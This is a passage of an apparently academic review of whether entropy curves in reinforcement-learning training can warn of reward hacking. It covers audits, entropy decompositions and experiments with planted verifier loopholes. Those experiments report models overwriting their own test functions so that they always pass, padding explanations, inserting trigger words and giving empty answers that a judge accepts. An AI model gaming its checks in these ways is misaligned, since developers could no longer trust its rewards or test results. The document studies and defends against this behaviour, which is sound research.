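Proposition 4.1 keeps the verifier fixed and varies which accepted responses are truly correct. Paired runs instead keep the definition of a correct answer fixed and vary the verifier, which has a loophole in only one of the runs. The exploit earns 1 in that run and 0 in the other, so the two records differ as soon as the model samples it. Their entropy curves may then separate too. The proposition does not predict whether they will, or by how much, so a clear difference in an experiment would not contradict it.

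The result is also a worst-case one. It rules out a monitor that works for every definition of correctness, but entropy could still correlate with hacking across the environments that people build. Suppose an engineer has checked 50 earlier runs by hand, 25 hacked and 25 sound, and found that entropy fell below 0.05 nats in 20 of the hacked runs and 5 of the sound ones. If hacking is as common in new runs as in the old ones, a new run that falls below 0.05 nats has an 80% chance of being hacked. This is consistent with the proposition because the hand checks added information from outside the verifier. But the estimate relies on new exploits resembling the old ones. If the earlier exploits were short and repetitive and the next one is long and varied, the threshold may miss it.

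Prior knowledge helps much more with the text of the responses, which is also in the record. A programmer who reads a test function that checks nothing will recognize it as cheating, because they know what tests are for. This knowledge rules out the labelling in which that response is correct, so the impossibility argument no longer applies. An entropy value doesn't allow the same inference, because a good solution and a rigged test can both have an entropy of 0.1 nats.

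*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and lists what training reports should contain. It recommends including a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward, and advises "no reliance on entropy as a health signal".

### What a sample of audited answers adds

Moya and colleagues use "audit" to mean a trustworthy check of one accepted response. A single audit that finds an exploit is enough to show that exploits exist. If exploits make up a share q of accepted responses, then n randomly chosen audits find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A 95% chance of finding one takes 59 audits if q is 5%, but only five if q is 50%. Audits can also start before training. Zhang checked 16 sampled solutions per task from the untrained model against the stricter tests, and the results predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward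 wrong programs.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the course of training. From the audited exploits, they estimate the direction in weight space that makes exploits more common, then move the weights the opposite way. Because exploits and correct responses share weights, this step could suppress both, so they first remove the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. At least for small steps, this keeps acceptance unchanged, so correct responses gain whatever probability the exploits lose.

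They tested the correction on the twelve-digit task with Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right but an error in the others, so copying the hint was an exploit. The model first learned from a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, and then trained for 20 rounds. The table gives percentages on test prompts, averaged over five seeds for the trained models.

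| | Accepted | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Without the projection step, every accepted response audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Without the projection step, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

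Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 checks per run instead of 293 and reduced accuracy only slightly. The projection step, the more elaborate part of the method, did not improve the final result but reached it sooner. Under full auditing, correctness at round 5 was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without. The conditions were favourable, since the audits were always right and correct solutions were common when the correction began. The experiment therefore does not test whether the method can rescue a run from lock-in.

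### Splitting entropy by outcome, validity and strategy

The proposition leaves open what a fall in entropy consists of. Yu and colleagues' split of sequence entropy by verifier outcome continues inside the accepted responses. They divide these according to whether the reasoning is valid, and then divide the valid ones by solution strategy. Let p be the probability of acceptance, as before, v the share of accepted responses with valid reasoning, and h the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. In full, the split is

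H = h(p) + (1 − p) H_rejected + p [ h(v) + v H_strategy + v H_wording + (1 − v) H_invalid ]

H_rejected is the variety among rejected responses, and H_strategy is the variety of strategies among valid ones. H_wording is the average variety of texts within one strategy, and H_invalid is the variety among responses that the verifier accepts although their reasoning is invalid. The equation comes from applying the chain rule for entropy three times, and it is exact because the complete response determines its outcome, validity and strategy.

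Different events can produce the same fall in entropy, as an invented example shows. A model starts with 200 equally likely responses to a prompt, so its entropy is ln 200, or 5.30 nats. The verifier rejects 100 of them and accepts the other 100. Of those accepted, 80 are valid (four strategies with 20 wordings each) and 20 are wordings of one exploit. Training then leaves only 20 equally likely responses, so entropy falls to ln 20, or 3.00 nats. The table shows four ways this can happen, with each term already multiplied by its weight.

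| Term (nats) | Start | Four strategies, 5 wordings each | One strategy, 20 wordings | Exploit, 20 wordings | 20 rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety among rejected | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Valid or invalid | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of strategies | 0.55 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of wordings | 1.20 | 1.61 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
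| Variety among accepted but invalid | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Total | 5.30 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In the first of these outcomes, the model has stopped making errors and writes more uniformly, but it can still use all four strategies. In the second, it has lost three of them. In the third, it has settled on the exploit, and in the fourth, it has stopped solving the problem at all. Only the fourth outcome can be identified from the reward, which drops to zero. In the other three, the reward is 1, and the entropy and the size of its fall are the same.

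The exploit appears only in the term for accepted but invalid responses. Computing that term requires knowing which accepted responses are invalid, which the training record does not show. This is Proposition 4.1 applied to a single term. Yu and colleagues had to get their validity labels from a language-model judge, whose verdicts they compared with human labels. Even then, they did not estimate the variety of wordings within a strategy, so the full split is not something that training software could log.

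Token entropy has the same problem. One can average it separately over accepted and rejected responses, but telling exploits from correct responses within the accepted group requires the same outside labels.

### Invalid reasoning and exploits are different categories

Every invalid response in the example was an exploit, but in practice a response can be invalid without being an exploit. A model may make two calculation errors that cancel out and still reach the right number. Its reasoning is invalid, but if the task was to find the number, the response is not an exploit. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) audited the reasoning in mathematics responses with correct answers from two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, and judged about 7% of them unsound. An engineer who used the accepted-but-invalid term to measure hacking would count all of these as hacking.

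Gupta and Joshi point out that the boundary depends on what the designer wants to reward. If the goal is sound reasoning rather than a right answer, rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a verifier error. The opposite mistake is also possible. A judge who looks at the reasoning might well approve the wrong programs that passed in Zhang's experiment, because they read like honest attempts.

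To track exploits specifically, one can divide the accepted responses by correctness instead of validity, much as the earlier formula divided all responses into honest attempts and exploits. This removes the mismatch between categories but still requires a label for each accepted response. With those labels, the exploit share q measures hacking more simply and directly than any of the entropies.

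### Entropy measured only on accepted answers

One might hope to get around the problem by ignoring rejected responses, since much of the uninteresting variety is there. Fu and colleagues propose such a measure, which they call effective entropy. It uses the ordinary entropy formula but sums only over the responses y that the verifier accepts:

H_eff = − Σ π(y) ln π(y)

Effective entropy equals p H_accepted − p ln p, where H_accepted is the variety among accepted responses and p is the acceptance rate, so it changes with both. In the example with 200 responses, effective entropy starts at 2.65 nats and rises to 3.00 in each of the three outcomes with full reward, while total entropy falls from 5.30. The exploit produces exactly the same rise as the sound outcomes, so the rise does not distinguish them here, even though it may look healthier than the fall in total entropy.

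Fu and colleagues also derive how verifier errors distort the measure. Suppose that the verifier wrongly rejects each correct response with probability α and wrongly accepts each incorrect one with probability γ. The expected value of the measured effective entropy is then

γ H_seq + (1 − α − γ) H_eff

where H_seq is the entropy over all responses and H_eff now counts only the truly correct ones. The reason is that correct responses contribute H_eff to the total and incorrect ones contribute H_seq − H_eff. The verifier lets through a fraction 1 − α of the former and γ of the latter. The factor 1 − α − γ is the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones, the same quantity that decides the direction of learning in Rad and colleagues' model.

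A low rate of false acceptance can have a large effect, because wrong responses often contribute most of the entropy. If the total entropy is 20 nats, of which correct responses contribute 2, and there are 5% false acceptances and no false rejections, the measured value is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 nats, which is 45% above the true value of 2.

The formula assumes constant error rates, as Fu and colleagues note, but a loophole violates this assumption. The verifier accepts the exploit every time and may reject every other wrong response, so the overall false acceptance rate rises as the model uses the exploit more often. The measured effective entropy is then the contribution from correct responses plus the full contribution from exploits. Once the model consistently uses the exploit, nearly all of the measured entropy comes from exploits.

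This also matters for training, because Fu and colleagues add effective entropy to the GRPO objective as a bonus. They show that, in an idealized setting, the best policy under this objective spreads probability evenly over all accepted responses. With the leaky verifier in the example, that policy would give each of the 100 accepted responses a probability of 1% and so exploit the loophole 20% of the time. If the exploit had 320 wordings instead of 20, the rate would rise to 80%. The policy's effective entropy would then be ln 400, or 5.99 nats, which is higher than the correct responses could reach on their own.

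## Experiments with sound rewards: how far entropy falls without an exploit

An entropy alarm's false-alarm rate depends on how entropy behaves when the verifier checks answers properly. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used GRPO to train the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Token entropy fell from 0.72 nats to about 0.11 within 120 steps and stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 for the remaining 80. Over the whole run, accuracy on sampled responses rose from 21% to 47% with one random seed and from 23% to 50% with another.

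The responses also grew longer, from just over 100 tokens to about 130 on average, and slightly fewer of them followed the required format, so better formatting does not explain the gain. After entropy had levelled off, accuracy changed differently with the two seeds. When the model always took its most probable token, accuracy with one seed peaked at step 150 and then fell by 3.3 points, while with the other it was highest at the last step.

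### How often a low-entropy alarm would go off

Entropy can fall even further in larger models. The table compares Hou's run with four runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of mathematics.

| Run | Entropy at start (nats) | Entropy at end (nats) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou: 200 steps | 0.72 | 0.11 | 21–23%, 47–50% |
| *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*: sharpest fall in the first 50 steps | 0.25 | near 0 | 21.2%, 45.5% |
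| Jin and colleagues: one update per batch | 0.37 | 0.12 | 20.4%, 44.1% |
| Jin and colleagues: four updates per batch | 0.37 | 0.018 | 20.4%, 45.0% |
| Jin and colleagues: upper clipping limit raised from 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 20.4%, 44.0% |

The accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model are averages over five or six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, accuracy at least doubled in every row, whether entropy fell almost to zero or rose.

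Other studies describe similar falls. *STARE* (2026) reports a 5,000-step experiment on the same 7-billion-parameter model, in which the baseline's entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), models learned to solve problems that require searching for a proof. Entropy generally fell as validation accuracy climbed to 90%, though on harder problems a longer exploratory phase sometimes came first. Methods designed to preserve entropy do not necessarily prevent the early drop. In *PAEC* (2026), entropy fell rapidly at the start under both plain GRPO and three such methods, and the curves separated only later.

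Jin and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with 19 variants of the training recipe, which gives a rough false-alarm rate. Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, while average accuracy stayed between 42% and 46%. An alarm for entropy below 0.05 nats would have gone off in six runs, all of which had more than doubled the base model's accuracy.

Even if every hacking run also ended below 0.05 nats, such an alarm would multiply the odds of hacking by only 19/6, or about 3.2, raising a 10% prior probability to 26%. This estimate is generous to the alarm, because many of the 19 variants were attempts to keep entropy up. Ordinary GRPO ended at 0.023 nats with two updates per batch and at 0.018 with four, so a sound run with either recipe would normally set off the alarm.

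Training with a sound reward can resemble hacking in other ways. As Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to four, entropy fell faster and the training reward rose higher, but average accuracy on the test problems improved by less than a point, and pass@64 (at least one correct answer in 64 attempts) dropped from 74.4% to 71.3%. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model overfit to the training problems, though an engineer who saw falling entropy and a growing gap between reward and test results might well suspect an exploit.

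### Six objectives on the same problems

The sweep by Yu and colleagues is the most systematic comparison of training objectives. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, with one pass through the data and one random seed. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the reward depended only on whether the final boxed answer matched the known one. Within each model size, only the objective varied. The six objectives were GRPO, DAPO (a variant with a higher upper clipping limit), the covariance-based methods Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and the newer EP-GRPO and GTPO.

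GTPO's entropy was close to zero for most of training, yet it raised accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 48.6% to 61.0% in the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% in the larger one. Accuracy did not track entropy under the other objectives either. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and the best MATH500 score, 65.4%, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and scored 62.6%. In the larger model, KL-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks, and DAPO was best on MATH500.

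Some of these rankings could be due to chance. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and the results come from a single seed, so we can't tell how much they vary between runs. GTPO's result is less likely to be due to chance, because one model gained 12 points and the other 35, both with almost no entropy.

GTPO's pass@64 on MATH500 fell from 92.8% to 85.6% in the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% in the larger one, the biggest losses in the sweep. Yu and colleagues also grouped valid, accepted responses by solution strategy and computed the effective number of strategies. Every trained model they could assess had fewer effective strategies than its base model. GTPO kept the smallest share, 83.7% and 85.9%, while EP-GRPO kept the largest, 99.9% and 96.2%. Most of the correct strategies thus stayed in use even when token entropy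 was near zero, because the few tokens that decide between strategies barely affect average entropy.

Responses that the verifier rejected had higher token entropy than accepted ones at all 12 endpoints Yu and colleagues compared. The same held when they compared accepted and rejected responses to the same questions, although for the two GTPO models the difference was within the margin of error. Average entropy can therefore also fall harmlessly because the model writes fewer failures. For example, if accepted responses average 0.10 nats and rejected ones 0.15 throughout training, a rise in the acceptance rate from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.13 to 0.11 nats. The average would fall by the same amount if the newly accepted responses were exploits with the same entropy as correct ones.

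Low entropy on a wrong answer is not unusual even when the reward is sound. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities their model assigned to both its correct and incorrect responses, and that the gap between the two narrowed.

In one run in the sweep, which trained the larger model with Clip-Cov, MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses had begun to reach the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response then failed, so the rewards in a group were all 0 and training stalled, as it does in exploit lock-in when they are all 1. This failure is immediately distinguishable from hacking on the reward curve.

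### How training settings change the curve

The learning rate alone can change entropy severalfold. Hou tested three rates with the same model, problems and verifier. After 80 steps, the standard rate gave an entropy of 0.143 nats and 52.6% accuracy, while a rate about a third as high gave 0.516 nats and 45.4%. An alarm set at 0.2 nats would have gone off only at the standard rate, although the model was learning the task in both runs. At three times the standard rate, accuracy peaked at 47.8% at step 30 and then collapsed to 37.2%, below its level before training, even though there was no exploit.

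The number of updates per batch also affects how fast entropy falls. When a model makes several updates from one batch of responses, the later updates use text written by a slightly older version of the model. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. With two or four updates per batch, entropy fell to very small values within a few steps, and test accuracy then stopped improving consistently. With one update, entropy declined gradually. After 2,700 steps, the model averaged about 58% over two mathematics tests and one coding test, up from about 44% before training.

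He and colleagues conclude that faster collapse generally goes with worse test results. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' results, where four updates did slightly better than one, but the length of training may explain the difference. In He and colleagues' experiments, the runs with one update improved more slowly and overtook the others only after many steps, so a shorter comparison could favour the collapsed run. Their evidence is a good reason to prevent collapse, but the harm they describe is stalled learning, which can happen without reward hacking.

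A single update per batch doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, entropy fell to nearly zero with one update per batch, as it did with eight, and average accuracy rose to 50.1%. The single-update run used a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1 × 10⁻⁶ to compensate for the larger batch behind each update. Jin and colleagues trained the same base model with one update per batch at a peak rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and entropy ended at 0.12 nats. The higher learning rate might explain the difference, but neither study isolated its effect.

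Raising the upper clipping limit can make entropy rise instead of fall, as it did in the table above when the limit went from 0.20 to 0.28. The right setting depends on the model and task. In He and colleagues' experiments, limits of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the loss of entropy and improved test results, but at 0.28 entropy rose sharply and the results were no better. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with a different model, raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.26 increased accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, from 32.3% to 40.6%.

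Sampling temperature affects training and often the measured entropy as well. To sample at temperature T, software divides the logits by T before computing probabilities, so a temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. At temperature 0.6 the probabilities become about 0.975 and 0.025, and the entropy falls to 0.12 nats. A program that logs the entropy of the sampling distribution would record this drop even if the model's weights had not changed.

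The temperature also determines how varied a group of responses is. When He and colleagues set it to 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps. The model learned more slowly than at 1.0 and eventually stopped improving. Changing the number of prompts per batch or responses per group had little effect on entropy.

Some engineers add an entropy bonus to the training objective, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a coefficient of 0.001 was safe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40, and the model wrote largely meaningless text. Yet in an early experiment by He and colleagues, 0.005 prevented collapse and gave better test results than 0.001. They also ran the same recipe, with a coefficient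 of 0.001, on two sets of mathematics problems, and entropy fell steadily on one set but rose steadily on the other.

The amount of training data affects entropy even without a bonus. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616 similar ones, final entropy dropped from 0.118 to 0.024 nats, while average accuracy rose from 44.1% to 45.1%. An alarm at 0.05 nats would have gone off only for the smaller set. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that earlier fine-tuning alone also produced a fourfold difference in one measure of token entropy by step 10.

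Engineers can also choose the shape of the entropy curve. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) filters the sampled responses so that entropy follows a schedule, such as a straight line or a cosine curve. A steady decline in such a run mostly reflects the schedule. In agents that act over many turns, entropy may rise instead. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained small models on household, shopping and search tasks, and their entropy surged late in training, often when the reward had stopped rising or was collapsing.

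An entropy threshold for one recipe is therefore a poor guide to another. An engineer would need to set the threshold using runs with sound rewards and the same starting model, problems and settings, then do new reference runs after changing any of these.

### Imperfect verifiers and unaudited answers

The rewards in these runs are only approximately sound, because the verifiers are not fully reliable. He et al. compared several programs for checking mathematical answers and found that two of them too often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. The program they chose, Math-Verify, can still misjudge answers with unusual formatting.

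The problems can also be faulty. He and colleagues found incomplete questions in their training data, such as one that asks which number is greater than 0.7 but offers no numbers. These questions had passed a filter that required at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, so a model had produced the expected answer without enough information to work it out. They suspect that the model had seen similar questions before or that the answers were easy to guess. They removed between 1,000 and 2,000 such low-quality questions.

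Benchmark scores only partly guard against shortcuts, because most benchmarks also check only the final answer. Hou encountered an extreme version of this problem in a separate experiment that rewarded only correct formatting. At first the validation code used the same reward, so it reported the share of well-formatted answers, close to 100%, as the model's accuracy. Hou then scored every run with a proper answer checker, regardless of the reward used in training.

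Few of these studies examined accepted responses for shortcuts. Yu and colleagues used a language model to judge accepted answers, but they did so to count solution strategies, not to search for exploits. Undetected shortcuts could make the false-alarm rate look somewhat higher than it is, but they are unlikely to explain the main pattern. In Jin and colleagues' run with four updates per batch, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 45.0%. True accuracy would have failed to rise only if more than half of the answers the test counted as correct after training were wrong.

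A loophole can also lie outside the program that checks answers. In one experiment, He and colleagues limited responses to about 8,000 tokens and excluded longer ones from the advantage calculation, so running over the limit carried no penalty. More and more responses ran over, and overall accuracy fell even though accuracy among the finished responses rose. They regard this as a form of reward hacking. The run also used an entropy bonus that strengthened whenever entropy fell below 0.2 nats, so a low-entropy alarm would probably not have triggered.

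## Experiments with planted loopholes: what comes before an exploit takes over

To test whether entropy behaves differently when a model has something to exploit, researchers can plant a loophole and date the exploit's spread by also scoring responses with a check they trust. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, but they dated or forecast hacking from rewards, labelled responses and questions to the model, not from entropy. Their results therefore show when exploits take over and what comes first, but give only limited evidence of how entropy changes in the meantime.

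### Paired runs with a planted trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, came close to the ideal paired comparison. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In the control runs, the verifier accepted only correct answers. In the other runs, it also accepted wrong answers if the response had a chosen feature, such as containing the word "python". The rest of the training setup stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

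| What the verifier accepts besides right answers | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing (control) | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Only the last row shows reward hacking in the strict sense, because accuracy rose in the other runs, though by less than in the control. The two trigger words had such different effects because models using "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, while models using "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output.

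Egashira and colleagues tracked the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, but they did not define an onset. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, that share reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, and training stalled with many answers still wrong.

The study reports no entropy measurements, so these pairs cannot show whether the curves separate. Gupta and Joshi cite it to support a group of recommendations that includes their warning against using entropy as a health signal, but it offers no evidence on that point.

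The responses suggest that different exploits would affect entropy differently. Adding the single word "Certainly" to a long calculation should hardly change the average entropy over all tokens. In another run, the verifier accepted any response containing "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over. Such text is highly predictable, so its token entropy was probably very low.

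Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, from an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model judged mathematics answers. In 5 of 10 runs, the trained model collapsed, mostly to empty responses that the judge accepted, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. A model that always ends its response immediately has almost no entropy, so a low-entropy alarm would have gone off, but a plot of response length would also have revealed the problem.

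Egashira and colleagues also tested what makes a model learn to exploit a loophole. They trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Before training, they measured how common each phrase was and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a sound verifier. A negative value means those responses are worse than average.

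The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and a starting frequency of 12.8%, and accuracy in that run fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but started at only 5.9%. The model stopped using that phrase and reached 89% accuracy. Egashira and colleagues explain that such rare phrases fade because learning the task does not reinforce them. An entropy alarm would have to go off only in the first run, although both verifiers had the same kind of loophole.

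A run that starts to collapse may recover. When the verifier rewarded the word "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to climb again after about step 100. At 50%, the model did not exploit the loophole.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. They trained each model both with and without the ability to overwrite run_tests(), the function that tests its code.

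With that access, both models went through the same three phases in all five random seeds. For roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own code failed. The models then tried to solve the tasks honestly until about step 25. Few of these attempts succeeded, and the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. Gupta and Joshi report a final hacking rate of 99.9% for Phi-4-mini, which leaves almost no honest responses for training to reinforce.

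Wu and Tang found that the models returned to hacking because honest attempts earned too little reward. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could count towards each update, successful hacking began sooner in both models.

This sequence complicates the prediction that entropy rises while a rare exploit spreads and falls as the exploit takes over. Tampering was common from the first step, then declined, then came back in another form. Entropy might have dropped between steps 10 and 25 because the models were giving up on tampering that failed. An engineer could have mistaken such a drop for a warning of the hacking that followed.

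Wu and Tang labelled responses to determine when each phase occurred. They also measured a "shortcut" signal in the models' internal activations, but it rose in step with the hacking rate, so it is more useful for detecting hacking than for forecasting it.

### Two faults behind the same high reward

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute the true score of every response exactly. A set of rules determines whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email, based on ten features of the situation. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, has to explain the decision by citing the features it depended on and no others.

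The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a minimal sufficient set of reasons that the explanation covers:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The program then subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model for 150 steps on this exact score and, in separate runs, on several faulty versions of it. They evaluated every response with both exact and faulty scoring.

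One faulty version, the sufficiency reward, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so it does not penalize citing irrelevant ones as well. Late in training, one response cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of 0.55, but its sufficiency reward was 1.00. The recall-only reward has a similar weakness because it omits precision. The outcome-only reward depends only on whether the explanation states the right decision.

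All the runs in the table began with a true score of 0.731 on held-out cases. Pairs of values come from two random seeds.

| Reward used in training | Final true score | Features cited, start to end | Steps without an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 75 |
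| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 137 |

With the sufficiency reward, the model learned to pad its explanations. At the end of the first seed's run, the reward on held-out cases was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. The outcome-only reward reached 1.000 almost immediately because nearly every response stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight responses in the group earned the same reward and the training program skipped the update. The true score fell to 0.714, a change within the margin of error.

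An engineer who saw only the reward could not tell these two failures apart. Arunkumar and colleagues describe them using citation counts and skipped updates rather than entropy. But a skipped update leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's entropy on a fixed set of prompts can't change in that step. Entropy could change in only 13 steps of the outcome-only run, compared with 82 and 99 in the sufficiency runs.

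A long flat stretch of entropy at full reward would therefore suggest that training has stalled but would not show that the model is safe. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second implementation, one outcome-only run lost 0.094 of its true score relative to the control, and the sufficiency run with the same settings lost 0.093.

It is harder to tell whether entropy fell in the sufficiency runs. A model that always lists every feature has few choices to make, but so does one that always picks the right three. The number of features cited was a clearer sign, distinguishing the sufficiency runs from all the others within the first 50 steps, while the number of words stayed unremarkable. But an engineer would have to know in advance to count citations.

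The harm from the sufficiency reward varied widely. In ten runs with the second implementation, the true score ended between 0.017 and 0.096 below the control, compared with 0.204 and 0.232 in the original runs. One run collapsed to a true score of 0.401 even with the exact reward, using an early version of the training program that did not limit the size of gradients. A single pair of runs can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the loophole.

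Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for warning signs before training. They measured how often each faulty reward scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. The sufficiency reward scored the worse one higher 21% of the time, and the outcome-only reward did no better than chance. Combined with a short pilot run to see how often the reward saturated, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow. They also correctly predicted that the model would not hack a language-model judge, though Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected it to. The method gives a warning before there is an entropy curve to read, but it requires a trusted score for comparison.

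### What brings the onset forward or delays it

True performance may keep improving for a long time before hacking reverses it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that reward medical answers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. With the weaker judge, the score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint. The judges differ by more than a single loophole, so the comparison is not strictly controlled. Still, any fall in entropy during the first 200 steps would have coincided with real improvement.

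Measurements also have to be frequent enough to show which change came first. In the twelve-digit experiment, Moya and colleagues tested the model only at rounds 0, 5, 10 and 20. These tests were too far apart to show whether another signal changed before correctness fell.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see how they affect the onset of reward hacking. In their environment, CHERRL, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench. One judge scored the quality of each response. A second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise.

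Because the two scores were separate, Wang and colleagues could see how much of the reward came from the bias. They set the onset of hacking at the first step where the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. Six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset led to hacking.

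| Dataset | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

On VerInstruct, the bias towards particular words began first, then the format bias, then the self-praise bias. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. If 10% of good responses and 20% of poor ones have it, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) / (0.2/0.8), or about 0.44.

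Features with a low odds ratio had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good work, training reinforces both together. Egashira and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their trigger phrases. The evidence here is weaker because it comes from only six runs. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The 60-step window also ends just before the earliest onset, so the ratio in that run may partly reflect hacking that had already begun.

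These differences in onset matter for an entropy alarm because the ordinary fall in entropy tends to come early. In Hou's sound runs on school mathematics, entropy had levelled off by step 120. If entropy followed a similar course in CHERRL, the step-68 exploit would have begun during the ordinary fall, and the step-478 exploit more than 300 steps after it ended. An alarm triggered by that fall would give little or no warning of the first exploit and would come far too early to be informative about the second.

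Wang and colleagues did not use entropy to date onset. Their automated monitor, which looks for onset in the training log, works from prompts, responses and scores. Such a monitor has to detect onset quickly, because in five of the six hacking runs, use of the biased feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset.

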